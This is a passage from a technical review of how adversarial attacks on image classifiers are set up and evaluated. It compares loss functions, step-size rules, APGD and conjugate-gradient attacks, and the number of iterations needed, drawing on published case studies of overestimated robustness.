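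The fourth column shows results for a method from *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020). It maximizes a randomly weighted sum of the logits for the first two steps, then switches to the main loss. On a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, this lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% with the same amount of compute. On the four distorted networks, it achieves most of the improvement that margin decomposition does, so much of the benefit may come simply from leaving the initial direction.

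The table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because margin decomposition also starts with steps of 2ε and shrinks them, while the PGD runs used a small fixed step. Two other experiments isolate it better. In 20-step PGD with the same step size for every loss, z_r alone broke more images than the full margin on all four distorted networks. Ma and colleagues also put their two-stage loss into an attack that estimates gradients from finite changes to the input, changing nothing else. The attack's success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on the adversarial interpolation network and from 28.2% to 45.6% on the feature scattering network.

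Label smoothing is one suspected cause of the imbalance. It moves part of the weight in each label from the true class to the others, which tends to make the network give all wrong classes similar logits and flattens their gradients. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this gain was an artefact of the attack, since accuracy under margin decomposition hardly changed (44.70% to 44.54%).

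Random starts would often solve the one-pixel example, since any start below −1/3 leads to the wrong class. They help much less on images. The adversarial interpolation network still had 70.70% accuracy on 1,000 images after a hundred restarts of 400-step PGD. When Ma and colleagues tried each wrong class in turn, margin decomposition and DLR did about equally well, lowering this network's accuracy to 37.54% and 37.53%. The 45.07% in the table was therefore at least 7.5 points too high.

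### Taking turns with standard losses

Antoniou and colleagues divide a run into K equal stages and give each stage its own loss:

L = L₁ for steps 1 to T/K, L₂ for the next T/K steps, and so on up to L_K

Each stage of the attack starts where the previous one stopped. The tests covered combinations of cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses on 25 networks, using 100 steps of size ε/4 from the original image. Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss lowered accuracy more than either loss alone on every network. Compared with the better of the two, it lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 2.1 points on the four ImageNet networks. Switching between margin and DLR gained almost nothing, which suggests that the losses have to differ substantially for switching to help.

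Part of this gain doesn't require switching losses within a run. Antoniou and colleagues also ran 50 steps with cross-entropy and 50 with the margin loss, both from the original image, and counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. On the CIFAR-10 networks, these separate runs account for about 0.77 of the 1.05 points. Starting the second stage from the first stage's endpoint adds the other 0.28. An evaluator with a fixed number of steps can therefore get most of the benefit by dividing them between two separate attacks, one with each loss.

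Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss was more effective than the reverse order on all 15 networks, by about 0.3 points on the TRADES network. A likely reason is that cross-entropy takes several rival classes into account while the input is far from any boundary, and the margin loss then concentrates on the nearest rival. Switching was also more effective than adding the two losses with fixed weights.

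Antoniou and colleagues suggest that GAMA and margin decomposition may succeed because they change the loss, not for the reasons their designers give. With matching step-size schedules and one run of 100 steps, their three-loss attack left lower accuracy than GAMA on 11 of the 15 networks and lower than margin decomposition on 13. Most differences were below 0.2 points. These results fit the suggestion for ordinary networks, but the 15 included none of the four distorted networks in the table above. On those four, z_r alone beat the full margin without any change of loss, so the imbalance between the terms seems to matter.

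### Rescaling at every step

Yu and Xu designed MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy described earlier, to limit floating-point error:

L = CE(T · z / Δ, y), with T = 1

The program recalculates Δ, the gap between the two largest logits, at every step. This also changes how the loss weights the wrong classes. Suppose the logits are (4, 2, 1), with the true class first, and the attack lowers the true logit until they are (2.2, 2, 1). At both points, ordinary cross-entropy gives the second class 73% of the weight shared by the two wrong classes. With MIFPE, the second class's share rises from 62% to over 99%. The loss therefore starts with substantial weight on both wrong classes and ends close to the margin loss, much like a run that switches from cross-entropy to margin loss.

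This may explain MIFPE's gains on ordinary networks better than floating-point error does. On the TRADES network, the gap between the top two logits stays below 10, too small for the gradient to vanish, but MIFPE still lowered accuracy further than cross-entropy did after 100 steps (53.22% versus 55.21%). Yu and Xu also ran cross-entropy PGD in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic and measured nearly the same accuracy each time. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so accuracy should have fallen noticeably if rounding had been the main obstacle. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a practical remedy.

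On the Atzmon network, the cross-entropy attack does fail for numerical reasons, and MIFPE fixes this, lowering measured accuracy from 79.12% to 40.06%. The plain margin loss does almost as well, at 40.07%. MIFPE has a clearer advantage over the margin loss on a network trained with hypersphere embedding, whose top two logits differ by less than 1. Accuracy there was 61.43% with cross-entropy, 55.35% with the margin loss and 53.85% with MIFPE, close to the lowest known figure of 53.74%. Because the logits differ so little, cross-entropy probably spreads its weight over too many classes.

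### Gains at equal cost

The TRADES network, an ordinary adversarially trained model, allows a direct comparison. Each figure comes from a single 100-step run with ε = 0.031.

| Loss | Step size | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | fixed | 55.47% | Antoniou and colleagues |
| Margin | fixed | 54.21% | Antoniou and colleagues |
| Margin, with momentum | shrinking | 53.94% | Yu and Xu |
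| Cross-entropy, margin and DLR in turn | fixed | 53.41% | Antoniou and colleagues |
| Margin decomposition | shrinking | 53.36% | Antoniou and colleagues |
| GAMA | shrinking | 53.29% | Sriramanan and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy, margin and DLR in turn | shrinking | 53.26% | Antoniou and colleagues |
| MIFPE, with momentum | shrinking | 53.22% | Yu and Xu |

All four remedies improve on the best margin attack by 0.5 to 0.7 points and differ from one another by less than 0.2 points, or 20 images. The best result is still 0.3 points above the lowest figure on the project's leaderboard. On networks with distorted gradients, changing the loss can move the result by tens of points, but the right remedy depends on what distorts the gradients. For example, a logit margin needs no further correction on the Atzmon network, where GAMA's probabilities are useless.

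A 2025 test by Yu and colleagues compared GAMA, MIFPE and their own tuned version of MIFPE, which usually improved on the original by less than 0.1 percentage points. GAMA did better than both on two of three CIFAR-100 networks and on both ImageNet networks, although MIFPE had beaten it on all of these in 2023. The reversal seems to come from the step size, which the 2023 test reduced linearly and the 2025 test reduced along a cosine curve. MIFPE's result on one ImageNet network worsened from 29.60% to 30.06%, while GAMA's was 29.72% in both papers. Yu and colleagues probably reused the earlier results for GAMA and the three standard losses, since these match to two decimal places wherever the two papers' tables overlap. A ranking based on such small differences is weak evidence about the losses themselves.

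None of these attacks had become the usual test by 2025. Yu and colleagues still describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard, and each of its APGD attacks uses one loss throughout. The 2026 study of ballot classifiers also used APGD with a fixed loss in each run.

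## Step size and update rule

A PGD attack that takes K steps of size α can change a pixel by at most Kα. If it starts from the original image and Kα is smaller than ε, it cannot reach the edge of the permitted set, whatever loss it uses. The evaluator is then measuring robustness at the smaller budget Kα, even if they report it as robustness at ε.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that ten-step PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM to a small neural network that classifies network traffic records as normal or malicious. This was puzzling because PGD is meant to refine FGSM. They repeated the PGD attack with five step sizes at ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each feature. The accuracies below are averages over those budgets.

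| Attack | Farthest reach | Budgets out of reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 of 10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 of 10 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | none | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | none | 0.674 |
| FGSM, one step of ε | ε | none | 0.713 |

The values in the two middle columns come from simple arithmetic, assuming that the attack starts from the unaltered record. PGD outperforms FGSM only when it can reach every budget. With the smallest step, PGD hardly affected the network, whose accuracy on unaltered records was 0.774 in another part of the study.

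Rajhans and Khawarev explain the anomaly differently. They argue that repeated projection keeps PGD away from the boundary at small budgets. But the attack fell short at the large budgets, and projection puts a point that has overshot exactly on the boundary. They also count ten steps of 0.01 as 0.30 instead of 0.10. They consider the effect specific to tabular data, but *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports the same failure on images, where some standard step sizes left the effective budget well below ε.

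One recommended step size, ε/K, is just large enough for a pixel to move the full ε in K steps. If the sign of the pixel's gradient is reversed for one step out of ten, the pixel ends only 0.8ε from where it started. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* more cautiously treats the attack's path as a random walk. A random walk of K steps typically covers a distance of about √K steps, so the step size should be at least about ε/√K, which is ε/10 for 100 steps and roughly ε/3 for ten.

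The original PGD settings of Mądry and colleagues allow a pixel to move by at least ε. They used 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 for ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A random start makes the requirement stricter, because a pixel may start at one edge of the allowed range and have to travel 2ε to the other. With the CIFAR-10 settings, about one pixel in eight starts too far from the edge it needs to reach.

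### Steps that are too large

With sign steps of a fixed size, a pixel can take only a few values. Starting from the original image with α = ε/4, its shift can take nine values, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. With α = 2ε, every step moves the pixel to or past one edge of its range, and the projection returns it to that edge, so the attack visits only the corners of the permitted set. If the loss is highest with some pixels in the middle of their range, the attack jumps back and forth over that point.

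A fixed-step attack without randomness can reach only finitely many points, so it must eventually return to one it has already visited. From then on it repeats the same loop and finds nothing new. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this behaviour to end runs early without weakening the attack.

Theory also suggests that a fixed step size limits how closely PGD can approach a local optimum. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves, under idealized conditions that include a small Euclidean budget, that PGD with step size η ends within a distance of order √η from a local optimum. The upper bound on the number of steps is of order 1/η². Halving the guaranteed distance therefore requires a step size one quarter as large and up to sixteen times as many steps.

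Croce and Hein's results for individual networks show how much this matters. The attacks below maximize cross-entropy for 100 steps with five restarts. The first row is for the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues.

| Training method | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Momentum, ε/4 | Momentum, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
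| TRADES | 55.28% | 55.24% | 56.24% | 55.21% | 55.30% | 55.08% |
| Fast adversarial training (MNIST) | 87.16% | 87.40% | 90.19% | 86.30% | 87.23% | 84.74% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 66.50% | 61.15% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 71.48% | 68.88% | 69.36% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.16% | 58.24% | 51.29% | 58.23% | 54.17% | 54.80% |

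On the first two networks, ε/10 and ε/4 give nearly the same accuracy, while 2ε gives accuracy one to two points higher. On the last three networks, which have distorted gradients, 2ε gives the lowest accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The effect can be larger with the DLR loss. A network from bilateral adversarial training scored 61.40% at ε/10, 53.79% at ε/4 and 38.23% at 2ε. Testing only the customary ε/10 would have overestimated its robustness by at least 23 points.

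Under a Euclidean budget, the step size matters much less. Across the five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, all six combinations of step size and momentum gave results within about 0.2 points of each other for each loss. One likely reason is that a Euclidean ball has no corners, so even a very long step can end in any direction after projection.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared fixed step sizes from ε to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 150 iterations and ten random starts. A step of ε/10 was best on average for the max-norm, and ε/4 was best or nearly best for the Euclidean norm. In Croce and Hein's larger comparison, ε/4 usually did slightly better than ε/10 for the max-norm as well. These averages are a reasonable starting point for an ordinary network, but they are a poor guide to the best step size against an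 unfamiliar defence.

### Sign, normalized and raw gradients

The effect of the step size α depends on how the evaluator turns the gradient into a move. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is (0.3, −0.4, 0). The sign update moves them by α(1, −1, 0), the steepest direction for the max-norm. The normalized update divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, 0.5, and moves them by α(0.6, −0.8, 0), the steepest direction for the Euclidean norm. For a limit on the sum of absolute changes, *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) gives a third direction, which changes only the entry with the largest absolute gradient. Here, that moves the second pixel by −α.

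If the gradient became a thousand times smaller, all three moves would stay the same, but a move along the raw gradient would become a thousand times smaller too. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign update partly because it makes the step size easier to set, although it discards information about the gradient's size.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that information is useful by attacking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and tuning the step size separately for each update.

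| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the edge after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient, unclipped total | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The raw gradient starts better, perhaps because the sign version began from random points and the other two from the original image. It then falls behind, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to pixels that remain far from the edge. They also blame the projection, which erases part of what the earlier gradients contributed. Their own method therefore keeps a running total δ that may exceed the budget, and clips it only to compute the gradient and the final image:

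δ ← δ + α∇L(x + clip(δ))

With a budget of 8 and moves of +6, +6 and −2, ordinary projection clips after each move, so the pixel's change from its original value is 6, then 8, then 6. If the attack instead keeps an unclipped running total, that total is 6, 12 and 10. Clipping the total to the budget leaves the pixel's change at 8 after the third move, because the small reversal doesn't bring the total back below 8.

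In seven-step attacks at several budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this method left lower accuracy than sign PGD in 17 of 19 comparisons and tied in the other two. The largest gain was 1.15 points. So the sign is not essential under the max-norm, but the sign update is much easier to tune. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for the sign update and from 1 to at least 30,000 for the raw gradient.

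### Momentum and Adam

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced an attack that takes the sign of an accumulated gradient:

g ← μg + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,  z ← z + α · sign(g)

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. If a pixel's normalized gradients are 1, −0.5, 1 and −0.5, plain sign steps take it forward and back to where it started. With μ = 1, the accumulated values are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so all four steps go the same way.

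According to *Adapting Step-size* (2023), momentum steadies the update direction and can help the attack escape poor local maxima, and the momentum attack won both the targeted and non-targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) connects the steadier direction with transfer, where adversarial examples made on one model also fool another. Success at transfer doesn't show that momentum helps when the attacker has the model's own gradients. In Croce and Hein's results, which use a somewhat different form of momentum, it lowered accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.03 points on the first two networks with a step size of ε/4. With a step size of 2ε, it lowered accuracy by about a point or more on both, because it lets pixels land between the edges of the allowed range. Momentum therefore mainly protects against steps that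 are too long.

Adam divides a running average of the gradients, m, by the square root of a running average of their squares, v:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,  v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,  z ← z + α · m̂ / √v̂

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the constants are the usual defaults. On the first step, m̂/√v̂ equals the gradient's sign, so Adam and the sign update make the same move. If the next gradient has the same size but the opposite sign, Adam moves the pixel back by only about 5% of α, while the sign update moves it back by the full α. Adam thus takes shorter steps for pixels whose gradients keep reversing, which probably explains why Gowal and colleagues found it less sensitive to the step size and the most consistent choice overall.

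Taking the sign of Adam's update would remove this advantage. As *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) notes, the direction would be the same as in the momentum attack, since dividing by a positive number can't change a sign.

Gowal and colleagues also found models on which the sign update was more efficient, such as those with sigmoid activations, which flatten for large inputs. This may be because v changes slowly. If an attack starts where gradients are large and moves to a flat region, the old gradients keep √v̂ large and the steps become tiny.

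### Schedules that shorten the step

A step-size schedule can combine the reach of long steps with the precision of short ones. Gowal and colleagues usually start with Adam, the margin loss and a step of 0.1. They cut the step tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters, so a 100-step attack takes 50 steps of 0.1, 25 of 0.01 and 25 of 0.001. They found that a schedule can offset some of the weakness that gradient masking causes in an attack, without requiring many more steps.

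The same step sizes have different effects on different datasets because ε differs. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the first step size is 3.2ε and the last is about ε/30. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, they are ε/3 and ε/300, so the attack never takes the very long steps it takes on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues stress that these values need tuning for each model and dataset.

### How APGD sets its own step size

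Croce and Hein designed APGD so that the number of iterations is the only setting left to the user. Its first step is 2ε, and each later update consists of two parts:

z = P(x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)))
x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

P is the projection onto the permitted set, and η is the current step size. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move. With a Euclidean budget, the normalized gradient replaces the sign of the gradient.

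For example, a pixel may start unshifted, with a budget of 8, a step size of 16, and gradients that are positive, negative and positive over three steps. The first step brings its shift to 8 after projection. A PGD step from there would bring the shift to −8, but APGD changes it by 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −10, to −2. On the third step, a PGD step would bring the shift to 8, but APGD brings it to 3. Plain PGD would have produced shifts of 8, −8 and 8.

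At certain checkpoints APGD decides whether to halve η. It does so if either condition holds:

1. The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

An attack that bounces back and forth across a maximum raises its loss on about half of its steps, so it meets the first condition. The second condition applies to runs in which the loss often rises but never exceeds its previous highest value, for example because the attack is cycling. Whenever APGD halves the step, it also restarts from the point with the highest loss so far.

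The checkpoints are at fixed fractions p_j of the run:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, p_{j+1} = p_j + max(p_j − p_{j−1} − 0.03, 0.06)

The first interval takes up 22% of the run. Each later one is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 iterations therefore has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its step size of 2ε at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size is ε after the first, ε/2 after the second and ε/64 after the seventh. In the published algorithm, the checkpoint at 99 comes after the final update and has no effect.

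### When APGD wins and when it loses

Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD on each network and compared APGD with the best one. An evaluator could identify that version only by running all six. APGD still lowered accuracy further than that version on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Its gains on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were small, such as 0.25 points for standard adversarial training and 0.13 for TRADES in the table above. On the MNIST network, it gained 1.56 points.

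Most of APGD's losses were on networks where a fixed step of 2ε worked best, such as the three with distorted gradients in the table. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, and that PGD with such a long step acts as an "informed random search". Each step moves to a new corner of the permitted set, chosen using only the latest gradient signs, and the attack never settles in one region. APGD's momentum term and shrinking steps keep it closer to points it has already found, which is a disadvantage if the gradients there are misleading.

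The long step only partly solves the problem for such networks. It lowered the feature scattering network's accuracy to 57.31%, but AutoAttack, which also includes other losses and other kinds of search, lowered it to 36.64%.

Papers still used both fixed and automatic step sizes in 2026. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran 20 steps of ε/4, enough to cross the permitted range more than twice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) used AutoAttack, whose two versions of APGD set the step size automatically.

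### The conjugate-gradient attack

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept APGD's step-size rule but replaced its direction and dropped its momentum term. The conjugate gradient method comes from the solution of linear equations. On a strictly convex quadratic function of n variables, it finds the optimum in at most n steps if each step has exactly the right length. The attack, called ACG, computes

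y = ∇L(x_{k−1}) − ∇L(x_k)
β = −⟨∇L(x_k), y⟩ / ⟨s_{k−1}, y⟩
s_k = ∇L(x_k) + β s_{k−1}
x_{k+1} = P(x_k + η · sign(s_k))

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and s is the search direction. If the denominator is zero, β is set to zero.

Suppose the last gradient and direction were both (4, 1), and the new gradient is (−3, 1). The attack has overshot in the first pixel, while the loss still rises with the second. Here y = (7, 0) and β = 21/28 = 0.75, so the new direction is (−3, 1) + 0.75 × (4, 1) = (0, 1.75). ACG therefore moves only the second pixel, whereas a sign step on the gradient would also push the first pixel back by the full step.

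Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG with the margin loss on 64 networks from RobustBench, using 100 iterations and five restarts. ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of them in nearly the same running time, and a single ACG run often matched five APGD runs. The advantage was small. On the 17 CIFAR-100 networks, it ranged from −0.21 to 1.01 points, with a median of 0.41.

ACG's search points moved further than APGD's, and the highest-scoring wrong class changed more often during the search. Part of ACG's gain may therefore come from trying more classes, which an attack can also do by targeting each class separately.

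### A published attack on a robot with too small a step

A step size copied from an earlier paper can distort the evaluation of defences as well as models. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) re-examined a published attack on simulated robot arms. The attack places an adversarial patch in the camera's view. One robot had to put a can into a bin, and the other had to fit a square nut onto a peg. Jiang retrained the patch with the published step size of 0.0001 and then with 0.005, keeping the sign update, random seed and number of training passes the same.

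| Patch | Success rate, can | Success rate, nut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Step size 0.0001 | 0.185 | 0.700 |
| Step size 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Each figure comes from 200 trials. On the can task, a step of 0.0005 reduced success to 0.030, so the published step was one fifth of the size at which the attack stopped improving. The attack was likely weaker at the published step because the number of updates was fixed, and smaller steps could not change the input enough.

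Jiang then tested a defence that fine-tunes the robot's image encoder to respond less to the patch. On the can task, the defence recovered 44% of the lost success rate at the published step size, 10% at 0.0005 and 7% at 0.005. The fine-tuning did make the encoder less sensitive. On the same task, the encoder's gradient shrank to about a tenth of its former size but kept much of its direction. Jiang argues that this gives little protection against a sign update, which ignores the gradient's size.

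## How many iterations an attack needs

An attack that stops too early misses images that it could have made the model misclassify with more steps. Once an attack has stalled, though, more steps only waste compute. A high iteration count is therefore weak evidence of a strong attack unless the evaluator also shows how the attack progressed.

The concept of obscurity from Uesato and colleagues makes this more precise, because they define it relative to one particular attack, such as PGD with k steps. Let A be the true robust accuracy, A_k the accuracy measured after k steps, and A_∞ the value at which the same attack levels off. The error in the measurement then splits into two parts:

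A_k − A = (A_k − A_∞) + (A_∞ − A)

More steps can remove only A_k − A_∞. To reduce A_∞ − A, the evaluator has to change something else, such as the loss, the step size or the kind of search.

Most of the defences that Uesato and colleagues broke had a large A_∞ − A. Their attacks ran for at most 100 iterations and often finished in fewer than ten, so a better search mattered more than a longer one. PixelDefend may be an exception. Each query is so slow that they could test only 100 images, and they warn that an attack that used more computation might find further adversarial examples. They also argue that researchers who develop defences against a fixed attack may optimize the measured figure instead of true robustness. If that attack is short, a defence can look successful merely because it slows the attack down.

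### Where the loss levels off

Croce and Hein compared long and short attack runs on networks by Mądry and colleagues and on TRADES networks, using 1,000 test images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. They ran APGD separately with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. For every run, they plotted the best average cross-entropy and robust accuracy so far against the number of iterations.

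With any fixed step size, the loss tended to level off early at a suboptimal value. Extremely small steps delayed the plateau but didn't produce better results. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every iteration budget, and models' robust accuracy under APGD was lower in almost every case.

The APGD curves also differed by budget. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. This is because APGD decides whether to halve its step size at fixed fractions of the run, so the first halving can come after 6 iterations with a budget of 25 but only after 220 with a budget of 1,000. The longer run spends more time making large moves across the permitted set, which slows early progress but leads to better points. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 25 iterations would therefore give a worse result than completing a run planned for 25.

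On some models, an attack makes no steady progress even when it runs for longer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input make the output of such a network jump. The original evaluation had used 20 to 40 steps. When they ran PGD for 400, the loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at every step to find better directions. With 100 of these steps, they reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. This attack took a quarter as many steps as the 400-step run, but computed about two million gradients per image.

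### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a training method that penalizes a network for giving different logits to an image and its adversarial version. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks at ε = 16/255, against 1.5% for the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. A targeted attack pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class.

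Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began with the evaluation code that came with the defence. Its PGD attack took 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 significantly lowered the model's accuracy. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. The targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the model assigned 98.6% of the images to the attacker's randomly chosen class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

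The loss curves for individual images show why 20 steps were too few. PGD generally needed more steps to converge on the logit-pairing network than on an ordinary one. Both networks still ended at roughly 0% accuracy, so logit pairing had slowed the attack without making the network more robust.

The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% may partly reflect a difference between models, as well as the step count. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues don't give the released model's accuracy at 20 steps, so the size of the drop on a single set of weights is unknown.

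Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared short and long attacks on the same weights. They tested another network that Kannan and colleagues released, this one for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also trained their own networks with logit squeezing, a method from Kannan and colleagues' paper that penalizes large logits and needs less computation. The short attack took 40 steps of ε/30 on MNIST and 10 steps of ε/8 on the other datasets. The long attack took 200 steps of about 0.65ε on MNIST and 400 steps of ε/4 on the others.

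| Dataset | Training method | Short attack | Long attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing (released) | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the logit methods appear more robust than adversarial training under the short attack but less robust under the long one. Using the same short attack on every network therefore didn't compare them fairly. The long attack also used a larger step size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. The short attacks could move a pixel by only 1.25ε or 1.33ε in total, less than the 2ε that a random start may require.

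### The ensemble-diversity defence

Pang and colleagues published a defence in 2019 that trains several networks together and rewards differences in their predictions for the wrong classes, which should make it harder to fool all of them at once. They evaluated it with ten steps of PGD. According to Pintor and colleagues, raising the number of steps to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 0%.

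Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released ensemble on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, changing one setting at a time. They found that the step count had a smaller effect.

| Cumulative change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
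| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size accounts for 22 points and the additional steps for 16. Going beyond 250 steps made no difference. With the larger step size, A_k was 26% at ten steps and A_∞ was 10%, so an evaluator who relied only on longer runs would have reported 10%, although A was 0%.

Ten steps of ε/10 are just enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball from the original image, but often too few from a random start. This may explain why PGD tended to do worse from a random start than from the original image, an oddity Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the original results.

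A larger perturbation budget may explain why Pintor and colleagues reached 0% just by using 100 steps. They report ε = 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 tests, about three times the budget that Tramèr and colleagues used, and they kept the step sizes of the original evaluations. If the step was 0.001, as in the original attack at ε = 0.01, ten steps could use only about a third of the larger budget, and part of the drop would come from the longer attack being able to change the image more.

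### When individual images fail

An evaluator can check whether a run was long enough by recording the step at which each image is first misclassified. If f_k is the share of test images that first fail at step k, then

A_K = A_0 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

where A_0 is the accuracy before the first step. If many images still fail for the first time near the end of the run, a longer run would probably break more. The absence of late failures shows only that this particular attack has stalled.

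*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the 2026 study that used 20 steps of ε/4, recorded these failure times for three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. One network was trained normally, and the other two were adversarially trained with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each network, the study tracked 3,000 correctly classified images through one run at ε = 0.1. On the normally trained network, most images failed at the first step. On the network trained at 0.1, failures were spread over the run, and some images took many steps to fail. On the network trained at 0.2, many images had still not failed after all 20 steps.

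The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were much more alike, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. The study contrasts this similarity with the networks' robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but those accuracies are for attacks at ε = 0.2, while the loss curves are for ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the robust accuracies are also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so the comparison is poor evidence that average loss fails to distinguish weak networks from strong ones.

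Average loss can look flat while the attack is still breaking images. Suppose 30 of 3,000 images are close to the decision boundary late in a run, and raising the loss on each by 0.1 would push it across. Robust accuracy would then fall by one percentage point, but the average loss would rise by only 0.001, which is too little to see on a plot. The average loss can also keep rising when robust accuracy has stopped falling, because the attack is raising the loss on images it has already broken.

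This weakens the study's argument that 20 steps were enough because the loss curves had flattened before the end. Those curves are averages, and individual images can still fail late when the average is flat. The distribution of the steps at which images fail is better evidence, and Pintor and colleagues have an automatic test that checks each image separately for late progress.

### Cutting 100 steps to 40

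The most robust models take the most computation to test, because an attack can stop as soon as it breaks an image but must run every step on an image that survives. If 75% of images survive all 100 steps and the rest fail after ten, the attack averages 77.5 steps per image. Lowering the limit to 40 steps reduces the average to 32.5.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a new final layer for existing robust networks. The layer classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class. To save computation, Wang ran APGD for 40 steps instead of the standard 100 and used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets (2,500 images from each). Wang took the step limit from Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

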